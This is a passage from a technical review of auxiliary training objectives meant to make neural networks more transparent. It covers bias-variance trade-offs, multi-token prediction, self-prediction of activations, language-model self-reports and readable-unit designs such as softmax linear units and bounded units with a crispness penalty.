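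The auxiliary task also helped some students get near the ideal solution in the first place, an effect that Du and colleagues had suggested but not seen. Milanesio and colleagues calculated the average course of training for 900 combinations of teacher and starting point, with four hidden units in each network. With an auxiliary weight of 0.41, 825 students got near the ideal solution, compared with 457 without the auxiliary task. Only 6 succeeded without it and failed with it. Each student had as many hidden units as its teacher, though, and students with extra units may get stuck less often.

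### When the second objective moves the ideal solution

Most transparency objectives change which solution is best. For example, a penalty on the size of activations is lowest when all activations are zero, but such a network is useless for the main task.

An example with one parameter θ shows what this changes. Suppose that the best value for the main task is θ*, and that training on the main task alone gives an estimate t. The estimate is right on average but varies from one training set to another with variance v. The auxiliary loss is lowest at a different value m, and d is the squared distance between m and θ*. Minimizing (θ − t)² + λ(θ − m)² gives the weighted average θ = (t + λm)/(1 + λ), and the expected squared error is

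error = v/(1 + λ)² + dλ²/(1 + λ)²

The auxiliary loss reduces the variance v because m doesn't depend on the training set, but it adds bias, a systematic error that grows with d and λ. The example below uses d = 0.5 and λ = 0.5.

| Variance v | Error without the auxiliary loss | Error at λ = 0.5 | Best λ | Error at best λ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.083 |
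| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.0098 |

The same objective at the same weight can halve the error, leave it unchanged, or make it six times as large. Variance is usually inversely proportional to the number of training examples, so the amount of data could be the only difference between the rows, with each row having ten times as much as the one above.

The error is lowest at λ = v/d, where it equals vd/(v + d), which is always below v. A small enough weight therefore always helps in this example, but the best weight and the relative gain both shrink towards zero as the data grow. If d is larger than v, every weight above 2v/(d − v) raises the error. For v = 0.01, that limit is about 0.04. Du and colleagues' one-parameter example is the extreme case with no variance, where any positive weight raises the error.

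Developers typically pretrain language models on large amounts of text with little repetition, so an auxiliary loss has little overfitting to prevent. If the auxiliary loss moves the ideal solution, giving it a fixed weight then mostly adds bias, which more data won't remove. At λ = 0.5 and d = 0.5, the error levels off at about 0.056 however long training continues. Lowering the weight to zero late in training would remove the bias, but the model might then lose some of its readability.

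This argument probably overstates the danger for real networks. Even a huge corpus contains few examples of each rare fact or construction, so the variance may stay high in the parts of the network that handle them. A large network can also have many parameter settings that suit the main task equally well, and an auxiliary objective that selects among them doesn't hurt the main task, because d is zero. Fine-tuning on a small dataset raises the variance again.

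Experiments on small datasets fit the pattern. *Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotics for Quantifying Heterogeneous Transfers* (2020) combines data from two tasks in a two-layer linear network, and changing the sample sizes alone can switch the effect between helpful and harmful. In *ConceptM3oE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify brain tumours from tissue images, with extra losses for predicting features that pathologists recognize, such as dead tissue. With only 50 training cases, the macro-F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over tumour types, was 66.70%, compared with 56.41% for models without concepts. With the full datasets, the concept model was only competitive with unconstrained ones. However, the concept labels came from pathology reports and laboratory results, so some of the gain may come from this extra information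 about each training case and not from a narrower choice of solutions.

### Interpretability as a restriction on the solutions

The same trade-off appears when a developer rules out uninterpretable models altogether. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoided defining interpretability and asked what happens when someone insists on it. Take a set of classifiers, and suppose that some judge accepts a subset of them as interpretable. Learning means picking the classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training data, either from the full set or from the subset. The error rate on new data is the sum of two parts:

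- Approximation error is the error rate of the best classifier in the set. Restricting the choice to the subset can only raise it or leave it unchanged.
- Estimation error is the extra error from picking the wrong classifier because the training data are limited. A smaller set often lowers it, since fewer classifiers can fit the training data by luck.

Restricting the full set of classifiers to an interpretable subset lowers accuracy when it raises approximation error more than it reduces estimation error, and improves accuracy when it raises approximation error less. With far more data than the full set needs, estimation error is already negligible, so the restriction can't help much. It then lowers accuracy unless the subset contains a classifier about as good as the best one in the full set. *Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses this framing to argue that a trade-off between accuracy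 and interpretability exists only when none of the accurate models is interpretable.

A smaller set doesn't always have lower estimation error, though. The usual upper bound on this error is of order √(C/n), where C measures the set's complexity and n is the number of examples. If the set contains a nearly perfect classifier, a tighter bound of order C/n can apply. Suppose the full set has C = 1,000 and contains such a classifier, while the interpretable subset has C = 100 and doesn't. With 100,000 examples and ignoring constants, the bound is 0.01 for the full set and 0.03 for the subset, so the restriction could raise both parts of the error.

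Finding the best interpretable model can also be harder. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules made of three lists of conditions, where an input passes if it meets every condition on at least one list. Such a rule is fairly easy to read, but no efficient algorithm can always learn one in that form unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. An efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent rule that combines many small conditions, but this rule is much longer and takes more examples to learn. Similarly, a neural network might fail to reach a readable solution that is as accurate as the unreadable one it would otherwise find.

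Wang and colleagues adapted the argument to concept losses, which penalize solutions without ruling them out. They proved that limiting the concept error lowers an upper bound on the main task's error if the drop in complexity outweighs the increase in approximation error. The actual error may not follow the bound, and such bounds are usually much too loose to predict how well a large neural network will do.

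In *Supervised autoencoders*, Le, Patterson and White studied networks that reconstruct their input as well as predict its label. For linear networks, they proved that the reconstruction loss makes training stable, meaning that replacing one training example can change the predictions only slightly. In their experiments with a range of networks, the extra loss never harmed performance and sometimes improved it significantly.

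### How much capacity the tasks share

The effect of a second objective also depends on the size of the shared part of the network. In *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning*, Wu, Zhang and Ré (2020) analysed linear networks with one shared layer and a separate output for each task. If the shared layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, there is an optimal solution in which the network learns the same function for each task as it would from that task alone, so the tasks neither help nor harm each other. With fewer units, the tasks have to share them. Sharing helps if the tasks have similar solutions and data are scarce, and hurts if the compromise fits the main task badly.

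One experiment compared joint and separate training on six text-classification tasks, using recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. Joint training worked best with a shared layer of 100 units, whereas the best separate networks had 1,205 units in total. Average accuracy was 85.1% for joint training and 82.6% for separate training. Joint training lowered accuracy on two tasks, from 91.5% to 89.5% for telling subjective from objective sentences and from 85.7% to 78.7% for classifying types of question.

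The average gain is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes largely from two film-review tasks whose datasets draw on the same collection of sentences. Joint training may therefore have exposed the network to some of the test sentences. On the other four tasks, average accuracy fell from 84.3% to 83.5%.

Training on a second task can hurt the first even when the two have similar solutions. In a simulation, Wu and colleagues gave two tasks nearly identical solutions (cosine similarity 0.96) but inputs that varied in different directions. The second task hurt the first when the second had few examples, and helped once it had many. This matters less for a transparency objective that uses the same inputs as the main task, but it could matter when concept labels cover only an unusual part of the data.

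Extra capacity protects the main task only if the auxiliary objective can use separate units. In a large network, concept prediction through its own output can often use separate units, but a penalty on every activation can't because it also acts on the units the main task uses. Wu and colleagues also note that their advice to limit shared capacity contrasts with research on networks with far more parameters than training examples.

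### Multi-token prediction

Multi-token prediction in language models is a well-studied auxiliary objective whose effect changes with model size. An ordinary language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. In multi-token prediction, extra outputs called heads also predict later tokens, and training adds their losses to the main one. Developers use this method because it can improve performance and because the extra heads can speed up text generation by drafting several tokens at once. It is not meant to make the model more transparent.

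In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on computer code. They removed one shared layer for every extra head to keep the parameter counts equal. Multi-token prediction made the small models worse at writing programs and the large ones better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, which are both programming tests.

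The amount of training data also mattered. Models with 7 billion parameters were trained on ordinary text and tested on school mathematics problems. After 200 billion tokens, those trained to predict two tokens at a time did clearly better than those trained to predict one, but after 500 billion they did worse. Their advantage in summarizing text also shrank with more data. We would expect both results from the one-parameter example, but they come from only two training lengths.

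*Multi-Token Prediction Done Right* (Teoh, 2026) measured how much next-token prediction worsened. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, for models each trained on 31.5 billion tokens. The last column is for a modified version, Soft-MTP.

| Parameters | Next-token training | Multi-token training | Increase | Increase with Soft-MTP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 4.9% | 4.7% |
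| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 3.0% | 1.6% |

Multi-token training worsened performance on the main task at every model size, though by less in larger models. The gap would be wider at equal compute, because the extra heads added 26% to the computation per token in the largest model. Results on other tests were more favourable. Teoh removed the extra heads from the largest models and trained those models further on code. Given 64 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems, the next-token model solved 64 problems, the multi-token model 67 and the Soft-MTP model 72. An auxiliary objective can worsen the main-task loss and still improve a skill developers care about, but these differences amount to only a few problems.

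Soft-MTP reduces the variance of the gradient but adds some bias. When a head predicts a token two steps ahead, part of its gradient pulls it towards the prediction the model will make one step later, with more of the text available. The remainder depends on which token happened to come next in the training text. Teoh found that this remainder made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient reaching the shared layers and had about a quarter of the other part's signal-to-noise ratio. Soft-MTP removes this noisier part from the updates to the heads and the shared layers. The bias arises because the heads then learn to match the model's own imperfect predictions. It shrinks as the model improves, while the noise in individual tokens stays, which may be why Soft-MTP helps larger models more.

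Ordinary multi-token training does less harm in larger models. Noise doesn't explain this, since Teoh found that the signal-to-noise ratio of the remainder gets worse with size. The difficulty of the task may explain it instead. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) argues that exact prediction several tokens ahead is too hard for small models. In a model with 16 million parameters and 16 heads, the loss was higher and fell more slowly for each additional step ahead. *KORMo* (2025), which describes a Korean language model, also reports better overall results from next-token training in small models. But Teoh's models all saw the same amount of text, so the smaller ones had more data per parameter, and that alone could make an auxiliary loss less useful to them.

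The choice of target may matter as much as size. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) compared several objectives in models of about 1.5 billion parameters. Next-token training scored 40.4 across 22 language tests, while three versions of multi-token prediction scored 39.9, 39.3 and 35.8 despite training on 12% to 21% more text. But on Countdown, a planning task in which the model has to reach a target number by arithmetic, next-token training solved 46.4% of problems and the best multi-token version solved 58.9%.

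Their own method has the model predict its activations at later positions in the text instead of future tokens, so it is close to self-prediction. It adds at most 1% more parameters. With targets up to four positions ahead, its two versions scored 40.3 and 40.1 on the language tests, within the variation between training runs, and their next-token perplexity was almost identical to that of ordinary training. With targets up to eight positions ahead, they solved 56.1% and 56.7% of the Countdown problems. At this size, looking ahead seems to hurt performance mostly because the model has to predict exact tokens.

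## Training networks to predict their own activations

LightMTP trains a language model to predict activations that it will compute later in a text. Premakumar and colleagues instead trained networks to predict the activations they had just computed for the same input. The team set out to test their expectation that this would make the networks simpler, rather than whether it would improve accuracy. Complexity fell on their measures, but self-prediction may have reduced it only by shrinking the activations.

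### The experiments

The team trained networks to classify the digit images and CIFAR-10 photographs, and to label film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. They trained each version of each network ten times from different random starting points.

| | Digits | CIFAR-10 | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | ResNet-18, a standard image network, with an added hidden layer of 2,000 units | Word embeddings and a hidden layer of 128 units |
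| Activations to predict | Hidden layer | Added hidden layer and its input | Hidden layer |
| Auxiliary weights λ | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | 0.5, 1, 2 | 100, 500 |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent | Adam | Gradient descent |

The auxiliary weights are not comparable across tasks, because the squared error depends on how large a network's activations are.

The first measure of complexity was the standard deviation of the final layer's weights. A narrow spread means that many weights are close to zero, so some hidden units may have almost no effect on the output. The second was the local learning coefficient, also called the real log canonical threshold, which measures how precisely training has to set the parameters. Near a trained network, the parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form a region. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region falls roughly as ε^c, where c is the coefficient.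 For a single parameter θ with loss θ², the region has width 2√ε, so c = ½. Each additional parameter that affects the loss in the same way adds ½, while one that can change without affecting the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient means that the network effectively uses few parameters, which the team takes as a sign of less overfitting.

Researchers have to estimate the coefficient for networks like these by sampling. A program takes small random steps away from the trained parameters, with a pull that keeps it close to them, and records how much the loss rises. A smaller rise gives a lower estimate. The team removed the extra outputs before taking either measurement, so they compared networks of identical structure on the classification loss alone.

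The learning coefficient and the spread of final-layer weights were both lower with self-prediction on all three tasks. The learning coefficient fell steadily as the weight on the auxiliary objective increased, apart from some anomalous values in small digit networks. The spread of final-layer weights also fell as this weight increased on IMDB and in most of the digit networks, but showed no steady trend on CIFAR-10.

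The estimates of the learning coefficient may be unreliable. The method assumes that the trained parameters are at a minimum of the classification loss, but training with self-prediction minimizes a sum of two losses, which usually has its minimum elsewhere. The sampler can then find parameters with a lower classification loss, which makes the estimate too low. Premakumar and colleagues saw signs of this when the auxiliary weight was excessive. A milder bias at other weights would exaggerate the reduction they report. They also chose the sampler's settings by judging the shape of the loss curves, and a standard check on the quality of the samples gave lower values than they expected.

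### Accuracy on the main task

Self-prediction didn't improve accuracy on the digits or on CIFAR-10. The ordinary digit networks already classified nearly 100% of the test images correctly, and most of the self-predicting ones differed only marginally. The exceptions were the two smallest networks, which broke down at weights of 20 and 50, four of the 20 combinations of size and weight. On IMDB, accuracy rose slightly, especially at the larger weight of 500. The team concluded that self-prediction in most cases had no effect on accuracy or slightly reduced it.

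The gain on IMDB fits the usual pattern for regularization. That network has about 6.4 million embedding weights, and the standard training set contains only 25,000 reviews. The team trained for 500 passes through the data, so the network could easily overfit. A conventional penalty on large weights might have helped as much.

In an online post about the work, the team summarised the results more favourably, writing that complexity falls "without significantly affecting task performance" and that the approach may have a negative alignment tax. The first claim is fair for moderate auxiliary weights but not for the four combinations that broke down. The only direct support for the second is the small gain on IMDB. The team also proposes that self-predicting networks should be easier for people and other networks to predict, but these experiments didn't test that, so they don't show a gain in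 transparency.

### How self-prediction changes the activations

The post also argues that self-prediction differs from weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights. Let A be the list of hidden activations for one input, and let W be the matrix of weights that predicts them. Without a bias term, the prediction is WA and the auxiliary loss is

L_aux = ‖WA − A‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If W equals the identity matrix I, which copies its input, the loss is zero. The gradients with respect to W are

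- self-prediction: 2(W − I)AAᵀ
- weight decay: 2λW

Self-prediction pulls W towards the identity matrix with a strength that depends on the activations through AAᵀ, whereas weight decay pulls every weight towards zero regardless of the data. The team reports that W moves towards the identity during training but doesn't reach it, so the network isn't simply copying its activations.

This comparison is correct, but it can't explain the drop in complexity because it concerns only the weights W, which the team removed before measuring complexity. The auxiliary loss can affect the remaining classification weights only through the hidden activations, so the important gradient is the one with respect to A.

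A appears twice in the loss, in the prediction WA and in the target. Writing E for W − I, the two contributions are

- through the prediction: 2WᵀEA
- through the target: −2EA

and their sum is 2EᵀEA. If the activations move a small distance against this gradient, with step size η, their squared length changes by about −4η‖EA‖², which is −4η times the auxiliary loss. This is never positive, so the auxiliary loss pushes the activations to shrink until W copies them perfectly or the main loss pushes back.

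Suppose a single unit has an activation of 2 and a prediction weight of 0.5. Its prediction is 1, so the squared-error loss is 1. The gradient with respect to the activation is −1 through the prediction and 2 through the target, for a total of 1. A step of size 0.1 therefore lowers the activation from 2 to 1.9. Treating the target as a constant leaves only the gradient of −1, so the same step size raises the activation to 2.1. In this example, the shrinking comes entirely from the gradient through the target.

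A bias term lets the network predict each unit's average activation, so the remaining error comes from variation around that average. The auxiliary loss then pulls each activation towards the unit's average instead of towards zero. With or without the bias term, the network can lower the loss by making its activations less informative about the input. Training changes the activations only indirectly, through the weights of earlier layers, so their movement may differ from this calculation.

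### Whether shrinking explains the lower complexity

Smaller activations could leave a network with narrower final-layer weights by slowing the growth of those weights. The gradient on the weights is proportional to the activations, so if every activation halves, the weights grow half as fast under ordinary gradient descent. They would have to double to produce the same outputs, but they may still be growing when training stops, because larger outputs keep reducing the usual classification loss even after the network classifies every training example correctly. Accuracy could be almost unchanged, since it depends only on which output is largest, but the network's predictions would be less confident and its classification loss higher.

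The results for the three tasks fit this explanation to some extent. On the digits and IMDB, where the team used gradient descent, the spread of weights fell as the auxiliary weight rose. It showed no steady trend on CIFAR-10, where they used Adam, which largely cancels differences in overall gradient size. But the CIFAR-10 networks also differ from the others in many other ways.

Shrinking the activations could also lower the estimated learning coefficient. The exact coefficient doesn't change if one layer's activations shrink and the next layer's weights grow to compensate. But the sampler that produces the estimate takes steps of a fixed size, and changing a classification weight by a given amount affects the output less when the activation it multiplies is small. The loss therefore rises less, and the network looks simpler.

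Premakumar and colleagues compared self-prediction only with networks that had no auxiliary task. Reporting the size of the activations would be a start, and three control objectives could separate the explanations:

- **Block the gradient through the target.** The network still has to predict its activations but gets no direct reward for making them predictable. If the final-layer weights still become narrower, shrinking through the target isn't the cause.
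- **Predict random targets.** Each training example gets a fixed list of random numbers with the same average and spread as the activations. If complexity falls just as much, any extra prediction task of that size would do.
- **Penalize the activations directly.** A simple penalty, tuned to shrink the activations by the same amount, would show whether self-prediction adds anything to the shrinking.

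### Predicting future states in reinforcement learning

Researchers have already tested the first of these controls in reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to choose actions that earn reward. An encoder φ turns each observation x into a list of activations called a latent state, and the agent uses this state to estimate future reward. In latent self-prediction, a second network F predicts the next latent state from the current one, often with the agent's action as a further input:

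L_aux = ‖F(φ(x)) − φ(x′)‖²

Here x′ is the next observation. The world changes between observations, so copying the current state usually fails, and the agent has to learn something about how its environment behaves. Researchers use this objective to improve performance, not transparency. The objective has a trivial solution in which the encoder gives the same latent state for every observation.

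The usual safeguard is to block the gradient through the target φ(x′). *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave the first theoretical account of why this works. *Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) extended the result to agents that see only part of their environment. Both analyses assume that F is always the best possible predictor for the current encoder. In a linear network, the remaining error is then at right angles to the features the encoder already uses. Each small update adds only new directions, which leaves the lengths of the features and the angles between them unchanged, so features that start out distinct can't merge or shrink to nothing.

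Ni and colleagues then compared training with and without the blocked gradient on simulated walking and running robots. Letting the gradient through lowered the reward on every task and reduced the number of independent directions in the latent states from 50 to a much lower number. Agents trained with the gradient blocked lost fewer directions. Premakumar and colleagues left this same gradient path open, but the damage may be smaller in a classifier, because correct labels for every training example steadily train the network to keep its activations informative. An agent's reward estimates are a weaker and less stable training signal.

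*When does Self-Prediction help?* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) compares latent self-prediction with reconstruction, in which the network predicts the next observation. The analysis covers linear networks that estimate future reward while the agent's behaviour stays fixed. If the rewards depend on only a few of the patterns by which the environment changes, adding self-prediction leaves at least one solution that estimates future reward perfectly. Adding reconstruction can rule out every such solution, because the network's limited set of features has to represent whatever helps most in predicting observations, including details unrelated to reward.

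They tested these predictions with neural networks on five small video games, using 30 random starting points. Adding either auxiliary loss to ordinary training did at least as well as ordinary training alone, and often better. Self-prediction beat reconstruction in three games. When the auxiliary loss alone trained the encoder, reconstruction did much better than self-prediction, which failed to learn useful features in several games. Self-prediction therefore seems to need a main task that determines which features matter.

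The theory also predicted that self-prediction would be especially useful when observations contain irrelevant activity, but the evidence for this was weaker. Self-prediction had a small advantage in some games when the researchers added random noise to the screen. When they instead added two copies of another game played at random, no method had a clear advantage, and several agents learned nothing. Ni and colleagues found a clearer benefit on the simulated robots. As they added random numbers to the observations, performance declined much more slowly with self-prediction than with observation prediction. In 20 maze-like tasks with rare rewards, self-prediction beat ordinary training, but observation prediction did better still.

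*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a reinforcement learning method that uses latent self-prediction as an auxiliary loss. The paper reports that this loss was crucial in some environments and harmful in others, and suggests that this is because self-prediction helps the network retain information when rewards provide little.

### Training language models to report on themselves

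Language models can also predict their own behaviour in writing. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B to explain how a cue in a question affects its answer. In one task, a multiple-choice question came with a hint such as "Hint: A", and the model had to state whether its answer would change without the hint, and to what. The researchers took the correct explanations from the original model's behaviour. In most runs, they also penalised the model for moving away from that behaviour.

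Without the penalty, learning to explain the behaviour changed it. By the end of training, the model's answers with and without the hint both matched the original model's on only about 54% of questions. Almost all of the change was in the answers it gave with the hint. With the penalty, agreement was about 86%, and the explanations fitted the model's new behaviour better than the old behaviour, which the training labels were based on. On held-out questions where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79% of the time.

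Guo and colleagues also checked whether the model's behaviour had become easier to explain, the counterpart of activations becoming easier to predict. They trained a fresh copy of the original model to explain the trained model's behaviour. It was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the trained model's score at explaining the original, so the new behaviour was no easier to explain. The design makes this unsurprising, because the explanations were fixed text with no gradient through the target, and the penalty discouraged changes in behaviour. The result might have been different without the penalty.

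Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, found that fine-tuning four larger models on records of their own behaviour also changed that behaviour. The models learned to predict how often they would answer "yes" to various kinds of question. Their predictions improved on held-out kinds of question, but their tendencies shifted too, most in Llama-3.3-70B and least in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma-4-31B. The predictions of a model trained this way may therefore partly describe how it behaved before the fine-tuning.

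In three of the four models, behaviour on a test of demographic bias also became more like that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar detected this with a predictor that uses only the average behaviour of the other models. The correlation between Llama's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.22, but the correlation between the predictor and Llama's behaviour also rose, by 0.13. More than half of Llama's apparent gain in self-knowledge could therefore come from its behaviour becoming easier for anyone to predict.

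The gains were also narrow. Training Llama to predict features of its next response to a single prompt, such as the second word, raised its accuracy from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the correlation between its reports of its general tendencies and its measured behaviour rose only from 0.18 to 0.19.

Guo and colleagues also measured the general performance of two models trained on a mix of self-reports and other text. One learned to explain the effect of hints and also trained on chat logs. The other learned to explain when it refuses requests and also trained on web pages. The table shows the original model's score on each test in percent and each trained model's change in percentage points.

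| Test | Original | Hints and chat logs | Refusals and web pages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.0 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.3 | −1.7 | −4.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 54.5 | +0.3 | −6.7 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 55.5 | +2.3 | +0.3 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 57.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Winogrande (resolving ambiguous pronouns) | 68.1 | +3.2 | +4.1 |

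Most scores changed little, but the second model got noticeably worse at mathematics and at avoiding common misconceptions. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the chat logs or web pages alone, so it doesn't establish whether self-report training caused the losses or the gains.

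## Training individual units to be readable

Unlike self-prediction, objectives that act on single units aim for each unit to stand for one thing, so that a person can read a layer by looking at which units are active. Ordinary training rarely produces many such units. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a unit in an image network that responds to cats' heads, the fronts of cars, and paws.

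They suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own pattern of activity across several units. For example, two units can represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), if the network detects a feature when the dot product of the activations with that feature's pattern is positive. If only the first feature is present, the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. If the first two are present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The network is right in both cases. But if all three features are present, the patterns cancel out and it detects none of them.

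Superposition works best when features rarely occur together, which is true of most features of text. But it makes units hard to read. When two units represent three features, for example, one unit may respond to all three. Giving each feature its own unit would make the units readable, but the model could then represent only two features, so an objective that discourages superposition may reduce performance. Weight-sparse training also aims to make units easier to read, by limiting each unit's connections.

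### Softmax linear units

Elhage and colleagues tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function in a language model's feed-forward layers. Their function multiplies each unit's input by its softmax, a positive weight that is much larger for larger inputs and sums to 1 across the layer. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single strong unit, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), keeps almost all of its activation, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size, so a feature spread over many units becomes weak.

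The units became much easier to interpret, but the models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, restored performance. In models of up to 50 billion parameters, the loss matched that of ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

Some of the researchers measured readability by examining each unit for a minute or two, without knowing which model it came from, and judging whether a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. The share of units that passed rose from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the 64-layer model.

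LayerNorm may have restored performance by allowing superposition again, since it can amplify the weak features. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a unit that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right". Unrelated examples were much more common after LayerNorm, mainly among the weak activations, though the check was informal and not blinded. The readability test couldn't detect this problem because it covered only the strongest activations. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about using the test to compare architectures.

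### Bounded units and the crispness penalty

Oskin's July 2026 models combine a new kind of unit with an auxiliary loss. Each feed-forward unit first computes two operands, A and B, by passing weighted sums of the layer's inputs through an S-shaped function that keeps the results between 0 and 1. It then produces two outputs:

- A · B, which is large when A and B are both present
- A · (1 − B), which is large when A is present and B is absent

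If A detected plural nouns and B detected capital letters, the first output would mark capitalized plural nouns and the second would mark the rest. The weights that carry these outputs to the rest of the network are unconstrained. The attention layers, which gather information from earlier positions, use the same construction for the information they pass on.

Oskin applied the v(1 − v) penalty described earlier to every operand value v, with a weight of 0.003. The penalty pushes operands towards a clear "present" or "absent", a property Oskin called crispness. An operand counts as readable if more than half of its values on held-out text lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance across tokens is at least 0.003. The variance condition excludes operands whose values barely change with the input.

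### Why a constant satisfies the penalty

The penalty covers only the first of these conditions. Let μ be an operand's average value. Its variance is E[v²] − μ², where E means the average over tokens, so E[v²] equals the variance plus μ². The average penalty is then

E[v(1 − v)] = E[v] − E[v²] = μ(1 − μ) − variance

This loss is zero whenever every value is exactly 0 or 1, even if the operand doesn't respond to the input. The last column of the table shows a second loss, the variance floor, which Oskin added to fix this.

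| Behaviour of the operand | μ | Variance | Crispness penalty | Variance floor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 on half of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on 1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 on 0.1% of tokens, otherwise 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Variance enters the identity for the crispness penalty with a minus sign, so at a fixed average, more variance lowers the penalty. The identity therefore doesn't support Oskin's description of the penalty as "a variance-minimizer in disguise". However, training can also lower the penalty in an unwanted way, by moving the average to 0 or 1, where the variance is zero.

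The gradient helps explain why training might end there. The derivative of v(1 − v) is 1 − 2v, so the penalty pushes values above 0.5 up and values below 0.5 down. If an operand varies between 0.6 and 0.8 early in training, the penalty pushes all of its values towards 1 and the variation is lost. The main loss's gradient can counteract this only through the S-shaped function, whose slope is also v(1 − v). That slope is 0.25 at v = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at v = 0.999, so an operand stuck near 1 gets almost no gradient from either loss. In gradient interference, by contrast, the main loss's gradient continues to oppose the auxiliary one.

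### The collapse and its repair

When Oskin applied the penalty to the feed-forward operands, the collapse mentioned earlier (a LAMBADA perplexity of 240 instead of 153) left only 2% of them readable at the end of training. The readable share of attention operands also fell, from 27% to 20%.

The repair adds a loss for operands that vary too little:

L_floor = λ · average over operands of max(0, 1 − variance/0.003)

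The weight λ is again 0.003. The loss is zero for an operand that meets the variance condition and largest for a constant operand. The loss has to apply from the first training step because an operand that is already stuck recovers very slowly.

An operand that fires on 1% of tokens has a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, more than three times the threshold, so the variance floor doesn't penalize it. A minimum on the average activation could have forced it to fire more often. The variance floor does penalize operands that fire on fewer than about 0.3% of tokens, so it would push an operand that perfectly detected a word occurring once in a thousand tokens to respond to other things as well.

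With the floor on both the feed-forward and attention operands, LAMBADA perplexity fell from 240 to 144 and development perplexity (measured on held-out text from the training source) from 23.2 to 20.1. Oskin also applied the floor to one kind of layer at a time.

| Variance floor on | Feed-forward operands readable | Attention operands readable | Development perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
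| Neither | 2% | 20% | 23.2 |
| Feed-forward only | 23% | 34% | about 20.4 |
| Attention only | 8% | 49% | about 20.4 |
| Both | 25% | 45% | 20.1 |

Each floor alone recovered most of the lost performance but mainly improved readability in the layers it was applied to. With the floor on attention only, the model predicted text almost as well as the fully repaired model, even though 92% of its feed-forward operands remained unreadable. Good performance is therefore not evidence that a transparency objective has worked.

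A floor on attention alone repaired much of the damage, which would be surprising if constant feed-forward operands had caused most of the collapse. Oskin's explanation is that all the layers read from and write to a shared set of activations, so a repair in one place helps everywhere. Chance may also have contributed, because each result comes from a single training run. In a September follow-up, *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained eight conventional models of the same size that differed only in starting point and data order. Three failed to train properly, with perplexities of 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5, so an unlucky run could have produced the 23.2 without any penalty.

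Unreadable operands can even accompany slightly better performance. In *Legible-by-Construction* (Oskin, 2026), half of the feed-forward units were ordinary, and some models had a second penalty, in addition to the crispness penalty, that pushed operands towards 0. With both penalties, only 1.9% of the feed-forward operand values exceeded 0.9, compared with 17.5% with the crispness penalty alone. The second penalty especially affects units that compute "A and B". If each operand fires independently on 10% of tokens, both fire together on 1%, but if the penalty reduces each operand to 3%, they fire together on only 0.09%. Yet the model with both penalties got 26.6% of LAMBADA questions right, compared with 25.4% for a conventional model, presumably because the ordinary units did much of the computation.

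### A learned mixture of bounded and ordinary units

Oskin's earlier models had kept some ordinary units because training was unstable without them. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026), a model with only bounded feed-forward units broke down within about 16,000 of the planned 272,687 steps. The July models replaced the fixed division between bounded and ordinary units with a mixture inside each unit. A learned number α between 0 and 1 sets how much of the unit's output comes from the bounded operation and how much from an ordinary activation function. α starts near 0.9, and an extra loss that grows during training penalizes reliance on the ordinary part.

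This version had the most readable operands, 78% in the feed-forward layers and 50% in attention. Its LAMBADA perplexity was 143, about the same as with the variance floor and no mixture. No unit became fully ordinary, but only about 20% ended with α above 0.9, so most still passed on a substantial ordinary component. The 78% figure excludes that component because it counts only operands.

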